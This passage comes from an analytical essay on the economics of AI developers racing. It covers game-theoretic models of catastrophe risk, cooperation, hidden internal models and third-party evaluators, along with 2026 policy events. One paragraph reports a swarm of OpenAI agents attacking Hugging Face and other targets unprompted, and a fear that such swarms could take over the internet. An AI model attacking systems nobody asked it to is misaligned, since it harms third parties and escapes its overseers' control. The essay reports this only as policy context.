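| Firms racing | Chance of disaster | Value of arriving first ($ billion) | Each racer's expected result ($ billion) | Result for a firm that drops out ($ billion) |
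|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | +69 | −346 | −450 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | −450 | −554 |
| 5 | 35% | −39 | −509 | −600 |
| 9 | 37% | −105 | −607 | −663 |

The value of arriving first is 900 × (1 − p) − 1,800 × p, which is zero with four firms and negative with five or more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the invented race with five firms, a firm loses an average of $39 billion if it arrives first and $626 billion if it doesn't.

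The last column shows why a firm can't escape the risk by staying out. If one of five firms leaves, the other four go on racing with a 33% chance of disaster. The firm that left still faces the full risk and has given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A race between two firms is an exception in the invented example, because if one drops out, the other has no rival and no reason to take risks.

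The critical number of firms depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be for a firm compared with how good the prize is. It is four if a disaster is twice as bad as the prize is good, three if it is three times as bad, and six if it is one and a half times as bad. If a disaster is no worse than the prize is good, arriving first is never a bad bet, however many firms compete. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't use this result to tell whether the number of firms in today's industry is above or below the critical number.

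Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also ask what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make development safer, because developers spend some of them on safety, but when the number of firms is above the critical size, they make doom more likely. A limit on chips could therefore backfire if only two or three firms were racing. The model may also explain why some executives call for regulation while they spend billions on going faster, since a rule that slowed everyone would free them from a race they may expect to lose money on.

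### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a similar result from the theory of real options, which treats a chance to invest like a stock option that its owner can use now or keep. Normally, uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile. Tan models two rivals, meant to represent the United States and China, that each decide when to deploy AGI.

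The player that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and that player receives the value V minus a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise both players lose D. The payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Suppose V is $900 billion, π is 80%, I is $100 billion, S is zero and D is $3.6 trillion. Going first gives an expected loss of $100 billion, and going second gives an expected loss of $720 billion. If D doubles, both losses grow by $720 billion and the gap between them stays the same.

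A player prefers deploying to being second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is $125 billion in the example. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or $1,025 billion. Between these thresholds, both players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A bigger disaster widens it because D raises only the upper threshold. The option-pricing part of the model, a random path for V, doesn't affect either threshold.

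The race gets worse when a player believes it is more cautious than its rival. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 75%, going first appears to cut the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. In the example, that perceived reduction is worth 5% of $3.6 trillion, or $180 billion. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if its system had no commercial value.

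The model's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy anyway. If the rival would hold back too, a player could wait and lose nothing instead of $100 billion, so waiting would be the better choice. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint if a disaster would cost more than they would gain by going first. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and each assumes the other will deploy.

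The result also weakens as the follower's share grows. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting becomes at least as good as going first once the follower can expect about 43% of the value. A share near zero may be realistic for a struggle between states in which the winner gains lasting military superiority, but it is much less realistic for companies, since the second-best developer usually keeps plenty of customers.

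### When more rivals make the race safer

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that danger arises when a second competitor enters and that further competitors reduce it. This differs from the conclusion about the number of competitors in the later paper he co-wrote.

His starting point is the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's odds in a contest like Tullock's. But if any player crosses a danger level that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a player that is more careful than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that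 wants to win most.

In Polborn's main example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. When the contest strongly favours the most powerful technology, with an exponent of 30, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 35% with four and 23% with nine. With an exponent of 3, the chance falls from 7% with two players to 3% with nine. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible.

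The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whose recklessness can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the invented race for AGI above, only the winner's system can cause one. A firm with a one-in-nine chance of winning therefore faces only one ninth of the extra danger it creates, and a more crowded field gives each firm less reason for caution. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions further than everyone else raises the danger whether or not it wins. It faces all of that extra danger however many rivals it has, while loosening improves its chance of winning by less as the field grows.

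The table shows this for the invented race. The prize, the disaster cost and the exponent of 2 stay the same, and the only change is which firm's risk counts.

| Firms | Chance of disaster if the winner's risk counts | Chance of disaster if the highest risk counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 35% | 13% |
| 9 | 37% | 9% |

The column that fits AI depends on how a disaster would happen. If the danger comes from the first system to pass some level of ability, the winner's risk counts. If any developer's product could do the damage, for example because people can download it and strip out its safeguards, the highest risk among the developers counts.

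Even then, adding competitors can raise the risk. Polborn's result compares races in which the most eager player values winning equally, but each new entrant adds to the chance that one firm is more reckless. If three firms each value the prize at half the cost of a disaster, the risk is 16% (last column). If a fourth firm joins that values the prize at the full cost of a disaster, the risk rises to 23%, because the others loosen their restrictions to match.

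### Doubts about the prize

All of these models assume a large prize for coming first. In a patent race, the prize is large because the patent keeps rivals out for years. Frontier AI has no such patent, and rivals usually catch up with a leading model within months.

Suppose the hypothetical $900 billion prize is $90 billion a year in extra profit for ten years, ignoring interest. If followers catch up after four months, the prize is only $30 billion, and three firms would each spend about $7 billion to win it. Each would spend $20 billion only if the lead lasted a full year. Catching up narrows the gap between winning and losing, as the loser's reward does in Harris and Vickers' model. In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every developer publishes its findings at once.

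Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, argues that the prize AI companies are racing for doesn't exist. He writes that many people at these companies privately equate it with the pay of all white-collar workers, about $30 trillion a year worldwide. He points to the share prospectus of SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in which SpaceX puts its potential market at $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that is "Enterprise Application", although the world spends only $5–6 trillion a year on IT and software.

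Graylin thinks that as prices fall, most of the value of AI will pass from developers to the companies that use it, and then to their customers. Chinese developers push prices down because they can make a profit at a tenth of American training costs, even after giving their models away. Graylin also co-wrote a study of 51 company deployments, which found that the gains depended on how the company organised its work and never on which model it used.

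His historical example is Cisco, which made the equipment behind the internet. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion. It then lost more than 85% of its value in two years while the internet went on growing, and its shares didn't return to their peak until December 2025. This is better evidence about share prices than about prizes, because Cisco's revenue kept rising and its profits recovered, but investors had paid too much for the shares. Cisco also sold equipment to everyone, which makes it a closer match for Nvidia than for an AI developer.

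In June, Graylin put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $44 billion and expected the growth to run out, because customers had no loyalty and were buying partly for the novelty. Revenue has kept growing so far, reaching an annualized rate of about $68 billion in the third quarter. Growth has slowed, though, and a shortage of compute would hide a lack of loyalty for a while. The strongest reason to expect a lasting prize is the feedback Korinek and Vipra describe, in which a developer uses its best internal models to build the next ones. If it works, a three-month lead could grow instead of shrinking.

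Firms spend according to the prize they expect, even if the real one is smaller. If three firms expect $900 billion and the real figure is $90 billion, they spend $600 billion in total and lose $170 billion each on average. Expectations also affect the danger. In the invented race for AGI, where the winner's risk counts, the chance of disaster with three firms would fall from 31% to 6% if they expected a prize of $90 billion instead of $900 billion. *Against racing to AGI*, co-written by Leonard Dung, argues that advocates of racing overestimate the private benefits and underestimate the risks. If that is right, persuading developers of it would have some of the effect of a speed limit.

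### Numbers, margins and valuations in a race

The invented market supports four firms on its yearly profits alone. A $900 billion prize can support more, depending on how long the race lasts. If the race ends within a year, each of N firms expects $400/N² billion from customers and $900/N² billion from the contest, and pays $20 billion to stay at the frontier, so eight firms can enter. If it takes three years, each firm must cover three years of fixed costs, and only five can enter. If it takes ten years, only four can enter, because each firm's expected gain from the prize is small compared with ten years of fixed costs. Sutton's quality competition, by contrast, leaves room for three firms however much customers spend.

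Most of the extra firms are temporary, because they are competing for a prize and have no reason to keep spending once one firm has won it. This could explain why nine developers are racing today when three receive nearly all of companies' API spending.

With eight firms, the price-cost margin is 12.5%, half of what it is with four. Each firm also spends $98 billion on the contest while taking in $50 billion from customers, which makes its operating margin about −224%. In the three-year race with five firms, the price-cost margin is 20% and the operating margin about −65%. A racing firm can therefore run operating losses without making a mistake. OpenAI's losses are larger than its revenue, which is consistent with a race for something beyond this year's sales, but a fast-growing company with profitable models could look the same.

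Valuations can rise during a race without any good news. At the start of the three-firm contest, each firm is worth $100 billion on top of its ordinary business, because it has a one-in-three chance of $900 billion and is about to spend $200 billion. Once the firms have spent the money, that figure rises to $300 billion each, though their odds of winning haven't improved. At the end, the contest is worth $900 billion to the winner and nothing to the others.

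A disaster would also cost the firms' owners their investment, so a 31% chance of one should reduce the $300 billion to about $208 billion. Share prices leave out most of the other damage, because a share can't fall below zero however much harm the company does. Investors may therefore value the firms highly even when the people running them expect the race to end badly.

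## Testing whether cooperation would hold

A racing developer would often be better off if everyone slowed down, and better off still if only its rivals did, so a slowdown that would benefit every firm can still fail. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 analyze when it would. In Gan's model, each developer chooses its speed once, and the race slows if a rule binds everyone or if all developers publish their findings at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and respond, and restraint can last without any rule if the danger is great enough.

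### What a month's delay is worth

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts in every field. Each developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, and keeps the same division throughout. Any developer's models may cause a catastrophe, which would wipe out the value of all the developers. This risk rises as models become more capable and falls as safety researchers learn more.

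Delay helps because developers know more about safety when they reach each dangerous stage. Gan measures this benefit as V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the period. A total hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a total hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Developers hurry because arriving early helps them win a prize. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, instead of the 33% it would have if all three were level.

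Invented amounts make the trade-off clearer. Suppose three developers each have $300 billion of value that they keep whoever wins, and they compete for a prize of $900 billion. Each one's stake is 300 + 900/3 = $600 billion if there is no catastrophe. A developer that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways:

- Its chance of winning rises from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth $15 billion, or 2.5% of its stake.
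- It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its stake at Gan's interest rate of 3% a year.

Together that is 2.75%. The cost is the extra hazard, but the developer runs only one of the three sets of dangerous models, so its hurry adds V/3 to the industry's total. It will accept a month's delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%. Gan's general condition for a racing developer is

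V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the developers' combined value, here 900/1,800 or one half.

Under a common rule, all the developers move together, so nobody's odds change. The only gain from hurrying is the 0.25% of interest, and the developers as a group face the whole of V, so they accept a month's delay whenever V is at least r. The racing developer requires 33 times as much safety, 8.25%, to accept the same delay. Of that, 0.25 points come from interest, 0.5 from harm it can ignore because it falls on rivals, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

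### From the condition to the risk

In Gan's baseline, three racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint value, they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

That rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. The developers eventually finish only because their total compute doubles every six months. Gan also considers milder limits and the case where only one developer accepts them. The delays in the table follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.

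| Compute for capability research | Delay | Chance of catastrophe if all three accept the limit | If only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no limit) | none | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 months | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 15 months | 40% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 6% | 57% |

When only one developer adopts a limit, it achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit achieves when it binds everyone. At the strictest limit, the two rivals slow down a little, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, because they have only each other to beat. The developer that held back would arrive about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%.

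A promise by all three developers to keep to the strictest limit wouldn't hold either, because each would break it. At that limit, delaying another month lowers the hazard by only 0.25%, while a developer that expects to win by speeding up wants a reduction of 8.25%.

In Gan's model, two racing developers put 11% of their compute into capability research, finish in 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five developers put 95% into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance. Each developer keeps its own compute however many rivals it has, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

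### What the numbers rest on

The model assumes that the race will take 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan calculates the value of κ that would make three developers choose it. The model's results are the effects of changes such as adding a rule or removing a rival, and the reasons developers race so fast.

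The value of delay depends on another judgment from the same group, that strict safety regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause would have the same effect, and this sets how fast safety researchers learn in the model. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the time with dangerous models around. V would then be negative, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. The benefit of cooperation therefore depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time.

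The model also has no prices, demand or sales, which matters most for the crowded race. There, four or five developers put 95% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving nothing for customers. A real company that did this would soon run out of money. The 81% therefore comes from developers hitting a limit that real ones would never reach.

The gain from a common rule and the gap between the hurdles both shrink when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then cuts the chance to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing developer's hurdle is 7 times the common hurdle instead of 33 times.

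The contest also explains less of the problem with the 25% starting point. Its share of the blame is then 69% if Gan removes it before the other cause, which is that developers don't face all the hazard they create, and 20% if Gan removes it second. In the baseline, those shares are 91% and 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so removing either one greatly reduces the risk. In the baseline, removing only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while making each developer face all the hazard it creates, with the contest still in place, cuts it to 33%.

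The method doesn't work for starting points below about 12%, because developers would then put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5–10%. Those surveys weren't about a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with the 12% threshold, but a reader who accepts the 5–10% range can't use Gan's figures for racing and cooperation.

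### Publishing everything at once

In the model, the one way to slow the race without limiting speed is for every developer to publish its capability findings as soon as it has them. All three then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and the 7.5 points from the contest disappear.

Publication also stops developers from ignoring the harm to their rivals. One developer's extra research is now a third of a pooled effort, so it brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much as it would in private. Because the developer's time saving and its share of the extra hazard are both cut to a third, it compares 0.25% of interest with the whole of V, just as the industry does under a common rule. Total research falls to the same 0.06%.

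Real releases fall short of this. They come late, and the delay restores part of the contest. With Gan's κ, a developer that keeps a finding to itself for four months has a 40% chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals, instead of 33%. Developers also keep much of their research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

Today's open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, because publishing a finished model's parameters doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. The theoretical model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI and leaves out deliberate misuse, which instant publication could make easier.

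### Firms that watch each other

Gan's developers can't change their speed after they see what a rival does, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can switch to any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment. Their model also has a safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research can currently handle, which rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the leading firm is at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good.

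A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β a year. If both keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g times that rate but without risk.

Take a discount rate r of 0.10 a year, α − β of 0.05 and g of 0.5, and assume that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. In years of current profit, joint restraint is worth

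1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3

and joint racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

The two are equal when λ is 0.025, so joint restraint pays more than joint racing once the hazard passes 2.5% a year. That figure is simply the growth the firms give up by slowing down, half of 5%. If restraint cost them 20 points of growth a year, the hazard would have to pass 20%. (The model needs the discount rate to be higher than the growth rate of joint profits, or their value would be infinite, so it can't describe an industry that triples in size every year forever.)

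Two firms that both prefer restraint may still not practise it. Restraint is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by changing its own conduct while the other's strategy stays the same. In this model, the first cutoff for that is also 2.5%. Below it, either firm can break away and earn at least what it would in a race, so permanent restraint is impossible. Above it, restraint can last if both firms promise to race forever as soon as one of them speeds up, because a firm that cheats then ends up in a race, which is worth less to it than restraint.

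But racing can be an equilibrium too. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless has to compare racing with slowing down alone, which reduces its profit growth more than slowing down together would. Suppose α is 0.15 and β is 0.10. If a firm with a small lead drops to half speed, its profit growth falls by 7.5 points, half of 15%, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will slow down only if the hazard is above 7.5% a year. When the hazard is between 2.5% and 7.5%, two firms may therefore keep racing even though both would rather stop.

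| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint restraint | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing |
| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | Either |
| 10% | 6.7 | 13.3 | Restraint |

In the middle row, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This is the case where a public commitment or a round of talks could change the outcome without any penalty. Gan's model has no such case, since promises always fail in it.

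Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of the maximum speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 3%, because slowing down would reduce growth by less. But Gan finds that racing developers would offset part of the gain in safety by racing harder. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% after developers sped up.

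For firms already past the threshold, it may be too late to pause. In the example, at a hazard of 4%, two evenly matched firms would stop and wait if safety research could catch up within about three years. If that would take longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and the danger would continue in the meantime. An early agreement is therefore easier to reach than a late one, unless the danger has grown.

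The model has only two firms, equally good at development, and it counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find restraint easier to sustain.

### Hidden models

A promise to race if a rival cheats deters cheating only if the firms can see each other cheat. Developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the model.

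A cheating firm can race while its rival holds back, until the rival notices and responds. The rival can't close the resulting lead, because both firms are then racing at full speed. In the example, a one-year lag before the rival responds would leave the cheating firm's profits about 5% higher than in an ordinary race for as long as the race lasts, and a longer lag would raise them further.

Restraint can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. At a hazard of 2.6% a year, just above the first cutoff, the longest lag restraint can survive in the example is about three months. At 3% it is about 16 months, and at 4% more than four years. At 7.5% or more, restraint can hold whatever the lag, because even a secret race isn't worth the risk.

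These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. Faster growth would shorten them, since a few months' lead would then be worth much more.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders see their progress before deployment. They suggest that firms embed a third-party evaluator such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models. They probably understate the case for this, because they assume that an AI model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The incident that did most to start the 2026 debate involved agents that OpenAI was still testing.

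### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6–12 months.

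He did not ask for a halt. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step applies Fudenberg and Koh's model by letting outsiders check a developer's work before release. The second is a common rule for some developers, and the third would extend it to the rest. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, since competition law may treat them as collusion.

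He hoped that slowing down would buy "even an extra year or two". In Gan's baseline, the best common rule that allows at most a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while the unrestricted rule would cut it to 6%.

Other developers agreed, at least in public. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a report that Altman had told employees he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not want to coordinate. This matches the middle row of the table above, where a firm that would accept restraint races because it expects the others to race.

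Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back releases would make things worse, because each firm would keep advancing where its rivals couldn't see it and the lag would grow.

Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's own plan was hardly neutral towards China. It included restrictions on advanced chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Some critics say government intervention would protect the leading companies from competition.

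Gan's formulas can be used to estimate the effect of leaving one strong developer out. Suppose two of the three developers keep to the 5% limit and the third continues racing at 50%. The chance of catastrophe is about 55% instead of 40%, and the outsider has a 61% chance of winning the prize. Gan did not calculate this case, and the estimate assumes that the outsider doesn't change its speed, but it shows why each side wants the other to sign first.

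### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include the chip maker Nvidia and all five American companies on the list of nine frontier developers, but none of the four Chinese developers. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

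Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

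The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop their models. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from arriving a month earlier. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own speed.

The accord could also reduce the danger by making developers put more effort into safety. Gan tests a generous version, in which every developer raises its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, a larger drop than one developer achieves by nearly halting its capability research. But developers also raise their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, which again leaves nothing for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan doesn't assess how well the audits would work.

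Fudenberg and Koh finished their paper a few days before the accord was signed. In their model, restraint depends on firms learning quickly when a rival speeds up, which suggests checking whether the accord helps them do so. Its auditors check whether a company's safeguards work, and nothing requires the company to publish the results. If an auditor learns that a developer has doubled its pace, that won't support restraint unless the other developers find out. They might find out at the regular meetings, although the accord says those are about safety standards.

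A promise to slow down if others do is closer to what the model requires. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading developer that expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. This resembles the strategy that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, and it has the same weakness. If every developer makes this promise and waits for the others to move first, they can all keep racing without breaking it.

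### Six weeks alone

On 30 November, Anthropic acted first, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74% if one of three developers arrived six weeks late, and to about 72% if all three did. The delay would leave a developer only slightly worse off overall, because a racing developer has already chosen the speed at which the gain and loss from one more month cancel out. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

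The stock market doesn't show how costly the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this may not mean that investors didn't mind the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says Amodei published his announcement on Monday night, which would mean the rise came before it.

The announcement was part of a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing. Pacing would bar a developer from training or deploying a model beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. This is very close to Fudenberg and Koh's threshold, written as a legal requirement. A speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait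 before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

A wait of this kind would bind every developer covered by the law, which is the main thing the accord lacks. Its effect would depend on how often it applied. Gan's figures imply that a common delay totalling four months, which developers could reach by halving their research share, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. Safety experts quoted by Common Dreams said the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

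Firms can now see somewhat more of each other's progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published the estimate, which is the kind of information that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need about each other. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Some of the information that would reassure a rival would also help it catch up.

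## Working out the market that cooperation produces

If developers agreed on limits and kept to them, the industry's structure would depend on what they limited. The table gives results for the invented market. Its first row shows the unregulated race in Sutton's model with γ at 4, where firms compete by spending more on quality.

| Form | Firms | Price ÷ marginal cost | Each firm's yearly profit | Operating margin |
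|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race on quality | 3 | 1.50 | $14.8 billion | 11% |
| Spending capped at $20 billion, open entry | 4 | 1.33 | $5 billion | 5% |
| The same cap with three licences | 3 | 1.50 | $24.4 billion | 18% |
| The same cap plus $10 billion of compliance costs | 3 | 1.50 | $14.4 billion | 11% |
| One project at a regulated price | 1 | 1.05 | $0 | 0% |

### Caps on spending and speed

In the race, each of the three firms spends $29.6 billion a year. Capping spending at $20 billion would let a fourth firm enter, since it would earn $25 billion before that cost. The cap saves each original firm $9.6 billion but still lowers its profit, because the new firm takes customers and pushes down the price. If nobody could enter, each of the three would earn $24.4 billion after the $20 billion of spending. A developer's support for a spending cap may therefore depend on whether entry is also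 limited.

Customers are about as well off under the cap as in the race. The products are 9% worse but cost 11% less, so a dollar buys about 2% more quality. A tighter cap of $10 billion would let in six firms and leave them with operating margins under 2%.

A speed limit makes room for more firms by giving followers time to enter as the fixed cost, F, falls. The compute cost of a given ability halves about every eight months. If the frontier stood still for that long and all of F fell at the same rate, F would drop to $10 billion and the market would have room for six firms. After 16 months, F would be $5 billion and there would be room for eight. These firm counts are upper estimates, because F also includes staff costs and a real speed limit would probably slow the discovery of cheaper methods too.

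A rule could also fix how developers divide their compute. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give the example of 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. Anthropic would have to roughly triple the share it uses to serve customers, since serving paying customers took only about 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

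A rule that caps research spending at a quarter of what a developer spends on serving customers favours developers that already have customers. A developer that spends $20 billion a year on serving could spend $5 billion on research, while a newcomer that spends $1 billion could spend only $250 million. A flat cap would set the same limit for both.

### Licences

With three licences, customers pay 12.5% more than they would with four firms, so the same money buys 11% less. Keeping the fourth firm out is worth $19.4 billion a year to each licence holder, or $58 billion to the three together. Getting in is worth only $5 billion to the fourth firm, so the incumbents can afford to spend much more on lobbying than it can.

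The government could take the extra profit for the public by auctioning the licences. If plenty of firms could do the job, they would bid up to $24.4 billion a year for each licence, and the treasury would collect $73 billion a year. Prices would be as high as if the licences were free, because the number of sellers would be the same.

The United States has no formal licences for AI models, but it has a similar review process. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new frontier model before they share it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that the first proposal allowed 90 days. The delay before public release can exceed 30 days because the partner phase usually comes first. The order bars the government from turning the review into a mandatory licence.

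In practice the government has other ways to stop a release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off for all customers, and restored Fable 5 after 19 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) pointed out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private model.

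The review has no public rules either. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or who has access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026).

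Uncertainty of this kind can keep a firm out without any formal limit on numbers. Suppose the fourth firm in the invented market must spend its $20 billion before it learns whether the government will let it sell. It earns $25 billion if allowed and nothing if refused, so entry pays only if the chance of refusal is below 20%. Without a fourth firm, the three established firms would each earn $44.4 billion, so on the same terms their investment would pay at any chance of refusal below 55%.

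A shutdown is also costly for a firm that has already entered. With four firms, each takes in $100 billion a year, so a 19-day order covering everything a firm sells would cost it $5.2 billion in revenue. If the firm had already paid for the computing power, the loss would eliminate its operating profit for the year.

### Compliance duties

Rules can also leave entry open but make it more expensive. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules, describes the main state laws. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal, which would require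 independent audits before developers release covered models.

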